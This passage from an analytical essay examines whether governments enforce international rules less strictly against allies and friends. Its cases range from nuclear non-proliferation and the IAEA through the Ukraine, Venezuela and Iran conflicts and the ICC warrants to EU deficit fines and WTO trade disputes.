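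India was not a formal American ally, but Washington wanted it as a partner as China grew stronger. India could also be treated differently from Pakistan because it had no equivalent of the Khan network. It had joined more nuclear agreements, and by 2010 it scored higher than 36 other states on Kaplow's measure of support for non-proliferation, up from four in 1990. Those reasons may justify easier terms than Pakistan's, but they do not explain why the United States was willing to change the rule. Cavanna studied earlier American policy towards both countries and concludes that Washington repeatedly put other strategic goals ahead of non-proliferation.

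### Hiding a violation to protect the rule

A government may also hide another state's violation because it fears that others will copy the violator. Carnegie and Carson model this with an enforcer, a violator and a third state that might also build weapons. Only the enforcer knows for certain about the violation. If it reveals the violation and the violator does not stop, the third state may feel threatened or decide that the rule is no longer worth obeying.

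Suppose the enforcer gains 1 for each of two states that complies, and loses 0.2 if it hides a violation. If one state has a weapons programme, the other will start its own only if it learns that the first state's programme is continuing.

| Will the violator stop if exposed? | Will the other state copy it? | Value of revealing | Value of hiding | Best choice |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Yes | No need | 2 | 0.8 | Reveal |
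| No | Yes | 0 | 0.8 | Hide |
| No | No | 1 | 0.8 | Reveal |

Friendship with other states does not affect the enforcer's decisions in this example. Carnegie and Carson compared the model's predictions with American conduct in thirteen cases. The United States hid what it knew about Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. It revealed information about the other eight, including South Korea and Taiwan. They doubt that friendship explains the pattern, because India and Iraq were not American allies and the US government's view of South Africa and Pakistan changed over time.

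Their evidence shows that secrecy is not always a favour to an ally. But they explain publicity rather than punishment, and the United States revealed South Korea's programme unusually gently. They also judge whether a violator was likely to stop by what American officials believed at the time. Those officials might call an ally impossible to stop because they did not want to apply the necessary pressure. Kissinger's comment on Israel suggests this could happen.

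### How the atomic agency judged South Korea, Egypt and Iran

Within about two years, the agency's board considered undeclared nuclear work by Iran, South Korea and Egypt. South Korea was an American ally, Egypt received large amounts of American aid, and Iran was a rival. The board formally found only Iran in non-compliance.

South Korea told the IAEA in August 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium in 2000. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) records that they produced about 200 milligrams, with an average enrichment of 10% and a maximum of 77%. South Korea had also not declared a 1982 plutonium experiment, and did not acknowledge it when inspectors asked about it in 1999. It refused requests to visit its laser research centre in 2002 and 2003.

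These were tiny amounts. South Korea said the fuel in the plutonium experiment had produced 0.7 grams of plutonium, and the agency agreed this was the right order of magnitude. The agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. In a conclusion published by the IAEA (2004), the chair called the failure to report the work a matter of "serious concern" but welcomed South Korea's cooperation. The board passed no resolution and did not report the case to the Security Council.

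Egypt's undeclared material included 67 kilograms of a uranium compound and fuel rods enriched to 10%. Some of the undeclared experiments took place between 1990 and 2003. The director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported "repeated failures" in February 2005, but the board again passed no resolution. Egypt said it had misunderstood its obligations, which Goldschmidt considers a weak excuse.

Iran had hidden a much larger effort, including uranium enrichment, for many years. Even so, the board held back while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran. In 2003 they persuaded it to suspend enrichment and accept closer inspections. The board took more than two years to formally find Iran in non-compliance, in September 2005 (Gerami and Goldschmidt 2012). It reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, after Iran had resumed some of the suspended work, and the Council imposed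 sanctions that December, with Russia and China voting for them.

#### Was this a double standard?

Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argues that the agency treated Iran and South Korea by different standards. The article points out that South Korea had run a secret weapons programme in the 1970s, while American evidence of Iranian weapons work came largely from documents of uncertain origin. The agency later gathered more evidence about Iran, and in 2011 it judged its information on possible weapons work to be "overall, credible" (Findlay, *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, 2015). This weakens the article's comparison, though the board did not have all of that evidence in 2005.

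Goldschmidt, who headed the agency's safeguards department at the time, takes a more moderate position. He accepts that Iran's case was different, because inspectors found no sign of military involvement or a general policy of concealment in South Korea or Egypt. But he argues that all three states were in non-compliance, and that the board spared South Korea partly for political reasons. South Korea was taking part in talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and it would have been embarrassing to report South Korea to the Council before Iran.

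Findlay gives some direct evidence of favouritism. US State Department officials did not want South Korea, a key ally, to be treated like Iran, and South Korea itself lobbied against a referral. But the administration was divided. Under Secretary of State John Bolton suggested reporting South Korea, though some observers suspected that he wanted a precedent for reporting Iran. At the board meeting, the American ambassador argued that the violation was not serious enough for a referral.

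A rival could also receive lenient treatment if it cooperated, as Libya did. In December 2003, Libya admitted to a secret nuclear weapons programme and agreed to give it up. The board found it in non-compliance, but reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only". The United States later lifted sanctions. Goldschmidt thinks the board should have dealt with South Korea and Egypt in the same way, by recording the breach without asking for a penalty.

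Differences in scale and cooperation probably justified much harsher penalties for Iran, but they do not justify the board's avoidance of the word "non-compliance" for the other two. The favouritism was therefore mainly in how the board classified the violations.

### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear work in 2015 in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the International Atomic Energy Agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. These sanctions can hardly count as enforcement of the 2015 agreement. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by May 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the level used in weapons.

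On 31 May 2025 the IAEA sent its board a report on Iran. The report gave new details about undeclared nuclear material and activities at four sites, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025). On 12 June the board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel began bombing Iran the next day. The United States joined on 22 June with attacks on three nuclear sites, and a ceasefire followed two days later.

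The strikes count as enforcement because their declared aim was to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. But neither the board nor the Security Council had authorised force, and Israel had prepared its attack well before the vote. Israel called the strikes self-defence. Critics replied that no Iranian attack was imminent, and the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said he had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Israel had an undeclared nuclear arsenal and had never joined the treaty whose safeguards Iran had broken.

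Kaplow's data suggest that such attacks depend heavily on the relationship between the two states. Governments considered attacking another state's nuclear facilities in about 0.1% of his country-pair years. They were much more likely to do so when the two states were already in conflict, and less likely when they voted alike at the UN. Iran was a rival of both attackers, and earlier Israeli strikes had weakened its air defences and allies, which made attacking it less risky. In 2025, no American ally under NPT safeguards had a comparable stockpile of undeclared or highly enriched material, so this case alone cannot show whether an ally would have escaped attack.

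The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but they also made it harder to check whether Iran was complying. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was. UN sanctions returned that September, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026.

### Are allies favoured or stopped quietly?

The American record supports both readings, depending on which ally one looks at.

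| State | In public | In private | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1970s | Leaks, no official criticism | Threats to aid, loans and protection | Suspended its programme |
| Taiwan, 1970s–1980s | Little | Repeated pressure | Stopped, after secretly continuing |
| Israel, 1969 | Silence | Understanding not to test or declare | Kept its weapons |
| Pakistan, 1979–1990 | Aid cut, restored, then cut again | Requests for limits during the 1980s | Built weapons |
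| India, 2008 | Exemption from trade rules | Negotiations on safeguards | Kept its weapons |
| Iran, 2005–2025 | Sanctions, then air strikes | Negotiations | Programme damaged, future unclear |

Bell et al. (2023) include West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan among the allies that the United States coerced or persuaded out of nuclear programmes. These cases are good evidence that an ally cannot usually break the rule safely. In each, the ally depended heavily on American protection, and the United States had its own reasons to fear an allied bomb. Where the United States needed the violator's help, as it needed Pakistan's in the 1980s, it settled for much less.

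Quiet pressure is still enforcement, and it may work better than public sanctions because the ally can give in without humiliation, but enforcement is still uneven. A rival that has stopped its programme may still face sanctions or suspicion, while an ally that does the same usually keeps its aid and reputation. CNAS notes that severe sanctions on Iraq stayed in place even after it dismantled its weapons programmes in the 1990s. That gives other rivals less reason to comply, and their refusal then makes them look more deserving of punishment than allies.

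China's treatment of North Korea suggests that this pattern extends beyond the United States. China has had a defence treaty with North Korea since 1961, yet it voted for every round of UN sanctions on its ally's nuclear and missile programmes from 2006 to 2017. It often weakened the sanctions before voting for them and enforced them unevenly, because it feared a collapse on its border more than the weapons. Russia voted for the same sanctions, but in March 2024, while using North Korean ammunition in Ukraine, it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored them. As with Pakistan in the 1980s, the violator received more protection once a great power needed its help in a war.

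## The same rules applied to Russia, Israel and the United States

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force, except in self-defence or with Security Council authorisation. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela on 3 January 2026, and the United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. The Council authorised none of these attacks. Many of the same governments had to respond each time, so readers can compare how a government treated a rival and a friend.

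### How Western governments responded

Within about a week of the invasion of Ukraine, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU froze the Russian central bank reserves they could reach. European countries later gave up most of their Russian gas, although this raised their energy prices. They also said plainly that Russia had broken the law. When the UN General Assembly condemned the invasion on 2 March 2022, Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief, called the vote a condemnation of "illegal and unprovoked attacks on a sovereign state" (*Statement by High Representative Josep Borrell*).

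The same governments imposed no penalties over the US capture of Maduro and made few direct accusations. American aircraft bombed Venezuela's air defences, and troops fought their way into Maduro's compound. Venezuela's interior minister said that at least 100 people died. The day after the capture, all 27 EU members except Hungary supported a joint statement, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) as *Statement by the High Representative on the aftermath of the U.S. intervention* (2026). It recalls that states must uphold the UN Charter "under all circumstances" but does not say whether the United States had done so, and it repeats that Maduro lacked democratic legitimacy.

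European governments differed more in their own statements. *U.S. Allies and Adversaries’ Reactions to Operation Absolute Resolve to Capture Maduro*, from the American law and policy journal Just Security, collects what they told the Security Council on 5 January. France said the operation ran counter to the principle of non-use of force. Denmark, which had reason to worry because President Donald Trump wanted Greenland, spoke of a "dangerous precedent". Britain said Maduro's claim to power was fraudulent and reaffirmed its commitment to international law. Spain went furthest, joining five Latin American countries in a statement that the American action broke fundamental principles of international law, according to the Embassy of Colombia's *Joint Statement of Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Uruguay and Spain* (2026).

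By 1 February, no government had followed these words with a draft resolution on the raid in the Security Council or the General Assembly, according to the *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council. By contrast, in 2022 the Council voted on four drafts about Ukraine and met 50 times to discuss it.

In 2026 the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries outside the Cold War alliances, condemned the American raid on Venezuela as aggression but did not ask for a vote. A likely American veto is not enough to explain this, because members of the movement had proposed Security Council drafts after the United States invaded Grenada in 1983 and after it invaded Panama in 1989 to remove that country's ruler. The United States vetoed the Grenada draft, and Britain and France joined it in vetoing the Panama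 draft. The General Assembly then passed a text similar to the Grenada draft by 108 votes to 9, and its own text on Panama by 75 votes to 20.

### The war against Iran

On 24 February 2026 the General Assembly voted 107 to 12, with 51 abstentions, for a resolution supporting Ukraine's territorial integrity. Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Australia all voted for it. Four days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader.

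The same day, the leaders of Britain, France and Germany issued the *Joint E3 Leaders’ Statement on Iran* (UK government, 2026), which says they "did not participate in these strikes" and condemns Iran's retaliation against other countries in the region "in the strongest terms". It does not say whether the strikes that began the war were lawful. Their *Joint Statement by the Leaders of France, Germany and the United Kingdom* (Iran Watch, 2026), issued the next day, called Iran's attacks on its neighbours indiscriminate and disproportionate. British and French aircraft then helped shoot down Iranian drones, according to the Polish research institute OSW (2026).

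A year earlier, European governments had objected to similar vagueness about Russia. In February 2025 the Security Council adopted an American text in which it mourned the dead of the "conflict" in Ukraine and called for peace without naming an aggressor. The United Nations' *With 10 Votes in Favour, 5 Abstentions, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2774* (2025) records that Britain, France, Denmark, Greece and Slovenia, the five European members other than Russia, abstained. Britain and France wanted the Council to distinguish the attacker from the victim, but their statement on Iran condemned only Iran, which the United States and Israel had attacked first.

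Canada supported the strikes on the first day. By 4 March, Prime Minister Mark Carney was saying he supported them "with some regret" and that they appeared inconsistent with international law, though he left the final judgement to others, Newsday (2026) reported. His statements are unusually clear evidence that a government can recognise a friendly state's probable violation and still support the action.

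Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, condemned Iran's attacks on civilian facilities but declined to assess the legality of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. She told parliament that she lacked detailed information, including on whether the United States had acted in self-defence. The Star's *Japan’s Takaichi avoids comment on legality of US-Israeli strikes on Iran* (2026) quotes a senior official who gave another reason, that criticism might damage relations with Washington, which "would only benefit China and Russia". Takaichi was due to meet Trump two weeks later.

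Japan had faced a similar choice in June 2025. It strongly condemned Israel for attacking Iran, but when the United States joined in a few days later, it said only that the American strikes showed Washington's determination to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons, according to Adnkronos' *Iran Attacks to Be Focus of Takaichi’s 1st U.S. Trip* (2026). Israel and the United States had the same target and declared aim, but Japan depends on the United States, not Israel, for its defence.

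On 11 March the UN Security Council passed *Resolution 2817 (2026)* by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The resolution condemns Iran's attacks on six Gulf states and Jordan as a breach of international law. The condemnation was well founded, since Iran had hit civilian targets in countries that had not joined the war, but the resolution does not mention the attack on Iran that started the war. Pakistan and Somalia were the only Council members that voted both for this resolution and for Russia's rival draft, which called for an end to the fighting without naming anyone.

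### China, India and South Africa

China, India and South Africa abstained in votes on Ukraine in March 2022 and February 2026, and none of them has sanctioned Russia. If Western governments favour the United States, other governments may similarly favour Russia.

China probably applies the rules unevenly. It became the largest buyer of Russian oil and has never called the invasion of Ukraine illegal. Over Venezuela, it told the Security Council that the United States had "wantonly trampled upon" the country's sovereignty. Over Iran, it told the United States and Israel to stop their attacks at once and complained that Resolution 2817 ignored the root causes of the war. According to the Vietnamese state broadcaster VOV World, China later joined Russia in vetoing a draft resolution on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, again because the text left out the root causes. China has used the same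 phrase about Ukraine to avoid blaming Russia, but it did not ask about the root causes of the American raid on Venezuela.

China's abstention on Resolution 2817 complicates this, because China could have vetoed the text, which condemned only its partner Iran. But the Gulf states that asked for the resolution are also important oil suppliers to China, so China had ties to both sides.

According to Just Security, South Africa told the Council in January 2026 that a leader's alleged crimes do not entitle other states to attack that leader's country. That is a sound statement of the rule, and it also applies to Russia's claims about the Ukrainian government, though South Africa has been much less willing to say so.

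India comes closer to treating all states alike, largely because it avoids accusing any of them. In its first statement on the Iran war, published by the Embassy of India, Cairo (2026), India urged all sides to show restraint and respect sovereignty. In March the UN Human Rights Council debated Iran's attacks on its neighbours and, two days later, the air strikes on a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. India's ambassador expressed the same deep concern about the "evolving situation in West Asia" in both debates. India also abstained in June 2025 when the General Assembly demanded an end to the Israeli blockade of aid to Gaza.

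India's restraint also suits its interests. India buys Russian arms and oil, wants good relations with Washington, and has nearly ten million citizens in the Gulf. The foreign minister gave these citizens as one reason the war was of particular concern (Jaishankar, 2026, *Suo Motu Statement by EAM Dr. S. Jaishankar in Lok Sabha*).

| Government | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | US-Israeli attack on Iran, 2026 |
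|---|---|---|
| Britain, France, Germany | Condemned it and imposed heavy sanctions | Gave no view on its legality; condemned Iran's response |
| Canada | Condemned it and imposed heavy sanctions | Supported it, with doubts about its legality |
| Japan | Condemned it and imposed sanctions | Gave no view on its legality; condemned Iran's response |
| China | Abstained; no sanctions | Told the attackers to stop; no sanctions |
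| India | Abstained; no sanctions | Urged restraint on all sides; no sanctions |

China and India imposed no sanctions in either case, so strictly speaking they enforced the rules evenly. China was still partial in what it condemned, while Western governments were partial in both their statements and their penalties.

### Warrants for Putin and Netanyahu

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and aggression. It has no police, so its 125 member states promise to arrest its suspects. In March 2023 it issued a warrant for President Vladimir Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children to Russia. In November 2024 it issued one for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, over alleged crimes in Gaza, including the use of starvation as a method of war. Neither Russia nor Israel is a member, but the court claims jurisdiction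 because the alleged crimes took place in Ukraine, which had accepted its authority, and in Palestine, which joined in 2015.

ICC members have hosted both Putin and Netanyahu without arresting them. Mongolia received Putin with an honour guard in September 2024, and Tajikistan hosted him in October 2025. Hungary welcomed Netanyahu in April 2025 and announced during the visit that it would leave the court. ICC judges found that Mongolia and Hungary had broken their obligations and referred both countries to the assembly of member states, which can criticise a member but cannot impose any real penalty.

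Mongolia and Hungary failed to make the arrests for different reasons. Mongolia was deterred mainly by Russia's power. It lies between Russia and China and imports nearly all its fuel from Russia, so it had good reason to fear the consequences of an arrest. Hungary did not depend on Israel in this way. Its failure mainly reflected the political alliance between its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, and Netanyahu.

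South Africa faced the problem in 2023, when it was due to host Putin at a summit. Its president asked the International Criminal Court to excuse the country from arresting him, arguing that Russia might treat an arrest as an act of war. Putin took part by video instead. A few months later, South Africa joined four other countries in asking the court's prosecutor to investigate crimes in Palestine, and it could pursue Israeli leaders this way without taking a comparable risk.

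In Europe, France changed its argument most clearly. It responded to the Putin warrant by saying that nobody responsible for crimes in Ukraine should escape justice, whatever their status. After the Netanyahu warrant, its foreign ministry said he had immunity because Israel was not a member of the court. Russia is not a member either, and in the Mongolian case the judges rejected the same argument about Putin. Other allies of Israel were more consistent. Canada, Ireland and the Netherlands said they would carry out the Netanyahu warrant, but he has not visited them, so their promises are untested.

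The United States, which never joined the International Criminal Court, changed its position just as openly. President Joe Biden called the warrant for Putin justified and the one for Netanyahu outrageous. According to The Jewish Press' *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* (2026), his administration gave the court evidence of Russian war crimes in 2023, although the United States had long argued that the court had no authority over citizens of non-members.

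Defenders of Israel point out that the court is supposed to act only if national courts are unable or unwilling to, and that Israel's courts are far more independent than Russia's. They also dispute that Palestine is a state that can give the court jurisdiction. These are legitimate legal objections for Israel to raise before the judges, but they do not entitle a member to ignore a valid warrant in the meantime, because the members left it to the court to rule on such objections.

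### American sanctions on the court

Trump authorised sanctions on the court's staff in February 2025, and 79 states responded with a statement supporting the court. Cyprus Mail (2025) reported that Australia, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Italy did not sign. Japan is also missing from the list published by the Government of the Netherlands (2025). The United States then sanctioned a series of judges and prosecutors.

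On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court as an institution, freezing its assets under American jurisdiction and restricting transactions with it. Human Rights Watch warns in *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) that banks and technology companies elsewhere may also stop serving the court for fear of losing access to the American financial system. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he expected allies who "rely on American service members for their defense" to rein in the court, according to ETV Bharat's *US Hits International Criminal Court With Sweeping Sanctions* (2026).

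Eight of those allies refused the same day. Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands said in a joint statement that they strongly disagreed with the sanctions (Daily Tribune, *Eight nations slam US sanctions on ICC*, 2026). Italy and Japan had not signed in 2025, so American pressure made two cautious allies more outspoken. This is hard to reconcile with the view that dependent states always keep quiet.

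But the United States faced only criticism. The eight ministers promised to help the court keep working and to hold talks with non-members, steps that would support the court without penalizing the United States. As a non-member, the United States had also broken no promise under the court's founding treaty, so its allies had less legal reason to punish it than to punish a member.

Temporary American licences let the court continue most of its operations for 180 days, until April 2027. If they lapse, the court's member states will have to decide how much they are willing to lose to protect it. The EU's blocking statute can forbid European companies to obey foreign sanctions, but using it would force those companies to break either European or American law.

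### Penalties over Israeli settlements

The best evidence that states do not habitually spare their friends is their treatment of Israeli settlements in the West Bank, which Israel has occupied since 1967. Most governments consider the settlements illegal, but Israel disputes this. Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Norway sanctioned two Israeli ministers in June 2025 for inciting violence against Palestinians. In June 2026 Britain sanctioned networks that financed or carried out settler violence.

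On 8 September 2026 Britain, France and Canada announced they would ban imports from Israeli settlements. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told Parliament that ethnic cleansing was taking place in parts of the West Bank and that Britain could no longer merely "call out" injustice. The three governments joined nine other countries, including Poland and Denmark, in saying that they would introduce such restrictions, would support European ones or were considering them.

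The bans will do Israel little economic harm. Khaleej Times' *UK, France, Canada sanction Israeli West Bank settlements* (2026) predicts hardly any effect on the £6 billion of annual trade between Britain and Israel, because the settlements export mainly small quantities of food and wine. *UK, France and Canada sanction Israeli settlements in West Bank*, by Fox, Liebermann and Shalev, adds that the British law will take six to nine months to come into force. National bans by EU members may also not be legal, since trade policy belongs to the Union.

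Britain took a risk by imposing the bans. Israel said it would close the British consulate in Jerusalem and expel British representatives from the centre coordinating the Gaza ceasefire. The American ambassador to Israel warned that British companies might lose public contracts in US states that penalise boycotts of Israel. These losses are smaller than those the United States accepted when it put an arms embargo on Turkey, but the bans still count as enforcement against a friendly state.

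The same penalty came much faster when Russia was the occupier. The EU banned imports from Crimea in June 2014, about three months after Russia annexed it. Israel had held the West Bank for 59 years when France joined the import ban in 2026, though the EU had long denied settlement goods the lower tariffs it gives Israeli goods. Russia formally annexed Crimea, whereas Israel has annexed East Jerusalem but not the rest of the West Bank. European governments also long hoped that negotiations would settle the West Bank's future. These differences could justify a delay of some years, but hardly one of several decades.

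### Do the differences between the cases explain the gap?

Those who defend the milder response to the United States can point to important differences from Russia. Russia has tried to conquer Ukraine and annex part of it, in a war now in its fifth year. The United States told the Security Council that it was not occupying Venezuela and had arrested an indicted drug trafficker. Many governments believed that Maduro had stolen the 2024 election. Iran had violated its nuclear safeguards obligations, supplied weapons to groups that attacked other countries, and violently repressed its own people.

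These are good reasons to impose heavier penalties on Russia, but not to avoid saying whether the other attacks were legal, because the Charter also protects states with bad governments. Chile, for example, did not recognise Maduro as president and still condemned the raid. Over 100 international lawyers based in the United States called the attack on Iran a clear violation of the Charter in Just Security's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026). Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Japan could have disagreed and defended the strikes as lawful self-defence, but they did not.

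Another explanation, from the legal scholars Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, is that mild Western reactions reflect general dissatisfaction with the law on the use of force. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026) disputes this. Shany and Cohen's explanation could work if governments wanted to allow strikes on dangerous nuclear programmes but still ban conquest. It would not explain the silence over Venezuela, which had no such programme.

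It is harder to say whether the United States escaped punishment because it is a friend or because it is strong. Neither fully protects a state on its own. Russia was punished even though it has as many nuclear weapons as the United States, and Japan condemned Israel in 2025 and Britain penalised it in 2026 even though it is a friend. The United States is both a friend and the main military protector of the governments that would have had to punish it. Analysts cited by Security Council Report think some European governments held back over Venezuela because they feared losing American support for Ukraine. If so, they tolerated one violation partly to keep resisting another, and their selective enforcement had little to do with friendship.

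The American record on Ukraine avoids much of this difficulty, because the enforcer, the violator and the violation stayed the same. In February 2023 the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution demanding Russia's withdrawal. In February 2025, after Trump had returned to office and opened talks with Moscow, it voted against a similar resolution, which passed by 93 votes to 18 with 65 abstentions, according to United Nations records. A year later it abstained. American officials could argue that a mediator should not take sides, and that may have been part of the reason. But Washington's relationship with Moscow had also changed, while Russian troops were still in Ukraine.

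## Whether automatic penalties remove favouritism

The United States could change its vote on Ukraine because no rule required it to vote the same way each time. An automatic penalty removes that freedom because it follows from a rule unless states act to stop it. But enforcement also requires someone to find that a violation took place and to carry out the penalty. Most automatic penalties automate only the decision to penalise, so a government that wants to protect a violator can still influence the finding or refuse to carry out the penalty.

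### European budget rules

Governments that share the euro promise to keep their budget deficits to 3% of GDP, because one government's overspending can harm the others. Dutzler and Hable (2005), in *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*, describe the procedure for dealing with an excessive deficit as it stood in 2003:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reports on the deficit and recommends action to the Council, where national ministers vote.
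2. The Council declares the deficit excessive and gives the government a deadline for correcting it.
3. If the government does too little, the Council declares this and gives it formal notice of the measures it must take.
4. If the government ignores the notice, the Council may demand an interest-free deposit, which can become a fine after two years.

Ministers had to approve every step after the first. In November 2003 the Commission asked them to take the third step against France and Germany, although Germany had been the main advocate of the rules. The proposals failed to win the required majority. Neither government could vote on its own notice, but each could vote on the other's. Dutzler and Hable attribute the result to mutual support between governments already in trouble and those that expected to be next. These governments acted more to protect themselves than to help a friend,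 much as France had done over Corfu in 1923.

The Council then adopted its own conclusions, which suspended both procedures and asked for slightly smaller deficit cuts than the Commission wanted. *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) annulled these conclusions because the Council could not rewrite its earlier demands without a new proposal from the Commission. But the court also held that a failed vote is not a decision, so it could not annul the Council's failure to act. A violator's supporters could therefore stop the procedure by withholding their votes.

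#### Reversing the vote

After the euro crisis began, the EU made fines harder to block. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011* (2011), when the Council finds that a euro-area government took no effective action, the Commission has 20 days to recommend a fine of 0.2% of GDP. The fine takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers, a larger share than a simple majority, rejects it within ten days.

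Suppose 18 ministers have equal votes and a qualified majority is 12. Seven ministers can block a fine that needs 12 votes in favour, but they need five more votes to block one that passes unless 12 ministers vote against it. The real rules also take population into account, but the effect is similar.

The regulation left two ways to avoid a fine. Ministers still had to vote that the government had taken no effective action. The Commission could also recommend a smaller fine or none because of exceptional economic circumstances or because the government gave reasons for leniency.

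Spain and Portugal used the second of these in 2016. On 12 July the Council found that neither had taken effective action, which legally obliged the Commission to propose a fine, according to the European Commission's *Stability and Growth Pact* (2016). The maximum was about €2 billion for Spain and nearly €200 million for Portugal, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes cancelling sanctions against Spain and Portugal* (2016). In its proposal on Portugal, the European Commission (2016) found no exceptional economic circumstances that would justify a lower fine, and it found none in its parallel proposal on Spain. It still recommended cancelling both fines at the governments' request, and the Council agreed on 8 August, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Excessive deficit procedure* (2016).

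Ministers who still wanted a fine would have needed a qualified majority to restore it. The rule was meant to stop a violator's friends from blocking penalties, but it also made the Commission's decision to be lenient harder to overturn.

The Local (2016) reported that the economics commissioner, Pierre Moscovici, said the public would not have understood even symbolic sanctions when doubts about Europe were widespread. Britain had voted to leave the EU a month earlier. Friendship may also have played a part, since the German finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, reportedly telephoned commissioners to argue against fining Spain, whose government was conservative like his own party.

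#### "Because it is France"

France had more success at an earlier stage. Its deficit had been above 3% since 2008, and the Commission had repeatedly given it more time. When someone asked Commission president Jean-Claude Juncker in 2016 why France kept getting exceptions, he replied "Because it is France", according to DW's *Dijsselbloem accuses Juncker of fiscal laxness* (2016). The Commission then insisted it treated all states equally, according to Reuters' *EU insists budget rules apply to all, including France* (2016).

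Juncker's remark proves little by itself. *An uneven playing field* (Baerg, 2016) summarises a study that offers better evidence. The study found that the Commission supervised larger and more Eurosceptic states less strictly than smaller ones, and that powerful states could get its recommendations changed. According to an article in Good Authority, the study examined the quality of supervision rather than how often states broke the 3% limit. A government that gets the Commission to soften its assessment may never face a vote on a fine, whatever the voting rule.

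The procedure changed budgets even without fines. Research described by VoxEU found that when the Council asked governments to cut deficits by an extra 1% of GDP, they delivered about 0.8%. Lenient recommendations therefore benefited the favoured states.

#### Bulgaria

The EU has never fined a state for an excessive deficit, but Bulgaria, which adopted the euro in January 2026, may be the first. In November the Commission recommended that the Council find Bulgaria had taken no effective action on its deficit. That finding would trigger a fine of up to 0.02% of GDP, about €23 million, according to EUalive's *Brussels moves to fine Bulgaria over budget blowout months after euro entry* (2026). Finance ministers meet on 11 December.

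The maximum fine is now a tenth of what it was in 2016. According to Antena 3's *Premieră în Uniunea Europeană*, the economics commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, explained that very large fines had made the rules too unattractive to enforce. A smaller fine does less harm to the enforcer, but it also gives the violator less reason to comply. Bulgaria's prime minister, Rumen Radev, called the fine financially symbolic but damaging to the country's reputation.

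*States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that on the same day the Commission left eight other procedures suspended, including those against France and Italy. The Commission expects Bulgaria to have a deficit of 5% of GDP and a debt of 33%, while France's deficit is above 5% and its debt above 110%. *Ue, Bulgaria e Ungheria bocciate sui conti pubblici* (Notizie.it, 2026) reports that the Commission gave France the benefit of the doubt, clearing its draft budget while noting that the outcome of the parliamentary debate was uncertain.

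What looks like favouritism towards a large state reflects rules that now focus on how fast spending grows. Bulgaria's net spending was heading for growth of 10.7% against a limit of 4.2%. In June the Commission found five states above the 3% deficit limit or planning to exceed it, but proposed a procedure only against Bulgaria, according to The Brussels Times' *EU flags Bulgaria’s budget deficit as excessive, sharpens fiscal scrutiny*. Size does not explain that earlier decision either, since three of the other four states, Estonia, Latvia and Slovenia, are smaller than Bulgaria. Radev called the fine unfair but gave procedural rather than political reasons, according to The Sofia Globe's *PM Radev says EC’s proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit* (2026).

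### Trade disputes

The World Trade Organization (WTO) makes both rulings and penalties automatic. Before 1995, a government that lost a trade case could block the ruling. Under WTO rules, a government that believes another has broken a trade agreement first asks for talks, and can then have a panel of experts hear the case. Members adopt the panel's ruling unless all of them object, and the winner is very unlikely to, so the ruling passes.

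The loser can appeal, and members adopt the appeal ruling in the same way. If the loser still does not comply within a reasonable time, the winner may ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs. Members must grant permission unless they all object. The retaliation may not exceed the trade losses that the violation causes the winner, and arbitrators settle disputes over the amount.

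Only the injured state may retaliate, so third states never have to choose between punishing a friend and ignoring a violation. This removes the favouritism that worried Botswana and China in the debate on countermeasures, but it also leaves a weak victim with nobody to punish a strong violator on its behalf.

The European Union was strong enough to enforce a trade ruling against the United States on its own. The United States raised tariffs on steel in 2002, and the WTO ruled against it in November 2003. The EU threatened duties on about $2.2 billion of American goods, and President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs that December. The EU prepared this penalty even though most of its members were NATO allies of the United States.

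Brazil, which was weaker than the United States but had a large market, partly succeeded. After it won a case over American cotton subsidies, arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by more than $800 million for 2010, with some of the retaliation against American patents and copyrights. The United States kept most of the subsidies but began paying $147 million a year to support Brazilian cotton farmers, and the two countries settled in 2014.

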